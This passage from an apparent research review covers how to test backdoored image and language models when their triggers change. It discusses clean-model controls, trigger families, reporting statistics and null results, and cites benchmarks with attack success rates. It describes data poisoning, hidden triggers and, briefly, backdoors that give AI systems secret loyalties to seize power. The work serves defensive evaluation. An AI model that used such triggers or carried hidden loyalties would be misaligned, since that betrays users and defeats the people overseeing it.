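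Their tests on similar voices measure the trade-off most directly, and they show that it is not strict. With Dench as the target, Whisper-large responded to her more often than Whisper-medium did (99.5% against 90.2%), but it also responded more often to the most similar voices (7.2% against 2.8%). This pattern did not hold across targets. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor for Michael Sheen's voice worked on 67.7% of his clips and hardly ever on anyone else's. The backdoor for Naomi Watts's voice worked on fewer of her clips (53.2%) but responded to 10.9% of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her.

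Krčo and colleagues chose those speakers using a standard measure of voice similarity, but the measure did not reliably predict who would set off the backdoor. Some similar voices set it off often and others never did. Among speakers with Dench's accent, two people caused all 22 of Whisper-large's false activations. A tester who had sampled a different handful of similar voices could have recorded no false activations.

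## How to test for changed triggers

A researcher who planted a backdoor knows the training trigger and can train a second model without the backdoor. Most of a good evaluation depends on these two advantages. A buyer has neither, and can mainly try possible triggers and judge how much to conclude if none works.

### Start from the threat model

The attacker's role determines how much poison to use in the test. Most research uses poisoning rates of 5% or less, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Those rates suit an outsider who has to escape notice, but a malicious model builder could poison most or all of the training data, so the paper also tests defences at high rates. *Malice in Agentland* sets up a separate experiment for each kind of attacker. When the attacker supplies poisoned training records, it varies the poisoning rate and tests whether data screening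 catches those records. When the base model already contains a backdoor, it tests whether fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor.

The threat model should also state what the attacker controls at test time. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't choose the light or the distance, so the test has to vary both. If the attacker can query the deployed model, the relevant figure is the highest ASR in the trigger family. Otherwise, it is closer to the average.

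### List every trigger in the training data

Testers need a record of what the model saw in training to tell whether a trigger is unseen. The record should describe examples as they reach the model, since random cropping, for instance, turns one trigger position into several. It should also include the examples that taught the model when not to produce the backdoor behavior. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, uses the phrase "the year is 2027" as a trigger and puts "the year is 2026" in the clean prompts. Both years count as seen, so testing whether the backdoor responds to other dates would require a year such as 2028.

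Benchmark data belongs on the list too. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who releases poisoned data that also raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to train on it. The poison can also be in a benchmark's test questions, if a developer trains on those or on examples generated from them. A trigger taken from that test set would then match or resemble one in the training data.

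### Hold out whole kinds of change

Before running the poisoned model, the tester should define the trigger families by specifying which properties may change and by how much, how many variants to draw, and how far they are from the training trigger. A tester who wants to screen variants first, as Feng and colleagues did, can do so on other models and then finalize the list.

At least one family should change the trigger in a way that training never did. If a network learned a white square at opacities of 0.1 and 0.7, then 0.4 is a new value of a property that already varied in training, while a grey circle is a different kind of change. The difference can be large. *BadEngram* (2026) plants a backdoor in a language model's memory component, with a sequence of tokens as the trigger, and reports these average success rates for three poisoned models:

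| Trigger at test time | ASR |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 96.60% |
| Shifted left | 93.83% |
| Shifted right | 95.05% |
| First five tokens only | 79.75% |
| Same tokens, reversed | 0.12% |
| Same tokens, rearranged | 0.08% |

A tester who only shifted this trigger would conclude that the backdoor tolerates change, while a tester who only rearranged its tokens would conclude that it needs an exact match. The five altered versions average about 54%, which isn't close to the result for any of them.

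It isn't always obvious what counts as a new kind of change. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden". That name never appears in the training data, but both words do, so the change is fairly mild. Phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama are a harder test, and in one Llama model they had success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model generalised from Biden to prominent US political figures. This is plausible, but it depends on how a model without the backdoor responds to the same names.

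### Run the same inputs on a clean model

The control is a model with the same architecture and training, but without the poison, tested on exactly the same triggered inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* treats the difference between the two success rates as the effect of the backdoor:

effect = ASR(f_poisoned, T) − ASR(f_clean, T)

Suppose a trigger family has an ASR of 90% on a poisoned network and 60% on a clean one. Out of 1,000 triggered pictures, the poisoned network gives the target label to 900 and the clean network to 600. The two groups must share at least 500 pictures, because 900 + 600 is 500 more than the total. At least 500 of the 900 successes (56%) are therefore on pictures that the clean network also gives the target label, and at most 400 depend on the backdoor. A tester who keeps the result for each picture can replace these limits with an exact count.

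The clean-network control can also reverse a conclusion about generalisation. Suppose the training trigger has an ASR of 98% on the poisoned network and 1% on the clean one. The family's ASR on the poisoned network is 90%, so the usual generalisation gap is only 8 points. But the backdoor adds 97 points to the training trigger's ASR and only 30 to the family's. The 30 points may understate the backdoor's effect, because the family already succeeds 60% of the time on the clean network and can gain at most 40 points. Fainter variants that rarely fool the clean network would give a clearer answer.

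A fair control removes the poison and restores any original examples it replaced. Training several clean models is useful because their weaknesses may differ between runs. Another useful control keeps the wrong labels but leaves out the trigger, since mislabelled examples alone might push a model towards the target class.

The poisoned model also needs baselines, measured without a trigger and with unrelated triggers. In *ToxScreen*, one Gemma model complied with 79% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 45% of those that didn't. In a backdoored Qwen model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of randomly chosen tokens changed the label of harmful prompts. For a backdoor against refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the median token other than the trigger had an ASR of 53%. When unrelated tokens work this often, 97% for another politician's name is weaker evidence than it seems,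 and the paper's main text gives no figure for those names on a clean Llama model.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original triggers also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and concludes that the trigger is not unique. But the same result would occur if the models had become easy to manipulate with almost any odd word. Testing the alternative words on a clean model, and random words on a backdoored one, would distinguish between the two explanations.

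The scoring rule can also create false successes. The test counted an attack as successful when Lelle's classifier answered a prompt injection with neither of its two labels. This makes sense for a security filter, which is useful only if it flags the injection. But a prefix that merely disrupted the model's output would also count as a trigger. The control would reveal this if the prefix disrupted the clean model's output equally.

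### Report more than the average

Suppose that 18 variants of a trigger work on every picture and two never work. The mean ASR is 90%, the lowest is 0%, and the spread is

√(0.9 × (100 − 90)² + 0.1 × (0 − 90)²) = 30 points

The mean ASR can also hide triggers that still work after a repair. If 18 variants now have an ASR of 0% and two still have 100%, the mean is 10%, which would look like chance on a ten-class dataset. A paper should therefore report the highest ASR in the family, which is the defender's worst case, and the lowest, which is the worst case for an attacker who can't choose the variant.

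*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the SSBA attack had an attack success rate of 99.7% with unaltered pictures, 94.2% after a colour shift and 1.7% after JPEG compression. The paper's average of 66.1% over six conditions includes the unaltered trigger, and the average without it is 59.3%.

The same results show why each altered test needs a measurement of clean accuracy. Smoothing the pictures cut the ASR to 18.5%, but it also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 93.4% to 37.4%, so a defender could hardly use it to block the trigger.

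The best and worst scores among variants are noisier than the average. If all 20 variants truly have an ASR of 90% and the tester tries each on 100 pictures, the lowest score will typically be about 84% by chance. Retesting the best and worst variants on new pictures guards against this. The tester also has to repeat the training, because the spread across variants of one network doesn't show how the next network would behave. With 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's adapters averaged an ASR of 69% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

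Averaging scores across general performance tests can hide damage too. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoors changed mean accuracy on four standard tests by at most about 2.5%, but changed accuracy on one of them, TruthfulQA, by up to 10 points.

To measure false activations, the tester needs many ordinary inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used 5,000 general-purpose queries for each model and trigger length. One-word triggers falsely activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of queries, and five-word triggers on 0.1%, or about five queries. Some inputs should also resemble the trigger. *PoisonForge* (2026), a poisoning benchmark for language models, keeps its target and benign test sets separate and reports how often the planted behaviour appears in the benign set, along with ASR and general performance.

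### What a null result is worth

A buyer who tries 300 possible triggers and sees no activation has learned something, provided that the 300 tests are independent. If each has a probability p of activating the backdoor, the probability of seeing nothing is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If n tests produce no activations, the activation rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 such tests put it below about 1%. The 57 ordinary prompts that Bullwinkel and colleagues used can rule out only false activation rates above about 5%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

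Tests that share a prefix may not be independent. Suppose a tester runs 300 tests by putting each of 20 prefixes in front of 15 messages. If success depends almost entirely on the prefix, the sample size is effectively 20, and the upper limit on the share of prefixes that work is about 14%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. With the *BadEngram* backdoor, a tester who tried 300 rearranged triggers would see no activation nearly 80% of the time. They could correctly conclude that rearranged triggers rarely work without learning that a shifted trigger works more than 93% of the time. Lelle's probe lists had the same weakness when they contained nothing close to the trigger.

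An attacker doesn't choose triggers at random. Random probes would almost never activate the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, but anyone with the key could activate it at will. A low activation rate on random probes is reassuring about accidental activation, but much less reassuring about an attacker who knows the trigger.

A tester can check the probes by first running them on a copy of the model with a similar backdoor planted in it. If they miss that backdoor, finding nothing in the original means little. The tester has to leave the planted trigger off the list of candidate triggers, however. In *ToxScreen*, one method tries about 24,000 random tokens and ranks them by attack success rate, but the researchers added the planted trigger to the list, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. Someone who didn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, but not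 every phrase.

### Search again after a repair

Triggers found before a repair are a poor test of the repaired model. The search fitted them to the old weights, so they may fail only because the weights have changed. Researchers testing a defence should therefore run a new search on the repaired model, as Abad and colleagues did, and publish how much the search could change the input and how many steps it took. If the search produces one pattern for many pictures, they should test it on pictures the search didn't use.

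The same search has to run on clean models, including some that have gone through the repair. Otherwise, a weakness that the repair created could look like a surviving backdoor. Repairs alone can do a lot of damage. In Abad and colleagues' 2025 review of defence papers, CIFAR-100 networks that had never contained a backdoor had an average accuracy of 39.6% after i-BAU and 82.4% after BadExpert, another defence.

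The 3/n limit doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing, because the search's attempts are neither random nor independent. Such a result shows only that this method failed with this amount of effort, so the paper should also report whether the method succeeds on an unrepaired copy of the model.

### The case against all this testing

Any choice of trigger family is partly arbitrary. Two laboratories could test the same network with different families and get family ASRs of 95% and 20%, and both could be right. An exact-trigger test has the same problem, because it uses a family with one member. Researchers can take the families from the threat model and publish the result for every variant, so that readers can discard variants they find unrealistic. Researchers shouldn't rank attacks by family ASR unless the families are comparable.

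Computing time is a more practical difficulty. The review by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 experiments, not counting failed runs and preparation. Changed triggers add relatively little to this. Testing five families of 20 variants on 9,000 small pictures takes 900,000 classifications, while training a network for 100 passes over 50,000 pictures processes five million and updates the weights as well. One set of clean networks can also serve as the control for every trigger used with the same data and architecture. Repeating the search after each repair takes a lot of computing, though, as does testing language models that write long answers. A laboratory with a small budget would do better to test a few very different families than many values of one property.

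An attacker who controls every character of a prompt does not need to vary the trigger, so an exact-trigger test with a clean control is enough for an unprotected model. Changed triggers matter once a defender blocks the known phrase or trains the model to ignore it.

### What a realistic benchmark should contain

In a post accompanying *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, keeping its abilities and behaving reasonably without the trigger. Many research backdoors are too crude to meet this standard. Some of their own also fell short because they made models much easier to manipulate in general. A model that complies with 45% of harmful requests without the trigger would probably never reach users.

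They also argue that a defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A normal model answers in Spanish after the instruction "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is harmless, so a search for any hidden rule would produce many false alarms. They assume the defender has the model's weights but not its training data. This fits someone who downloads a model, but not someone who buys a dataset and can inspect the poisoned examples.

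The review by Abad and colleagues recommends using varied datasets and architectures, choosing attacks that are hard to detect for different reasons, repeating runs, and testing each defence on models without a backdoor. It also recommends considering an attacker who knows the defence. Its guidelines don't mention changing the trigger after training.

Among the 2026 benchmarks, *ToxScreen* comes closest to testing trigger shift. It includes matched clean models, and its "Joe Biden" test uses a phrase absent from the training data. Unlike the five earlier benchmarks in its comparison, it also varies the trigger's position, but only between models. Its token search uses the position from training, so it doesn't test a trigger that has moved. The trigger-shift protocol of Feng and colleagues tests one network with many unseen trigger variants, but only on images.

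The planted behaviours are also mild compared with what some researchers fear. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who give advanced AI systems secret loyalties and use them to seize power. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model recognising its situation rather than a particular word. To test such a backdoor, researchers would have to vary the whole situation, which none of these benchmarks yet does.
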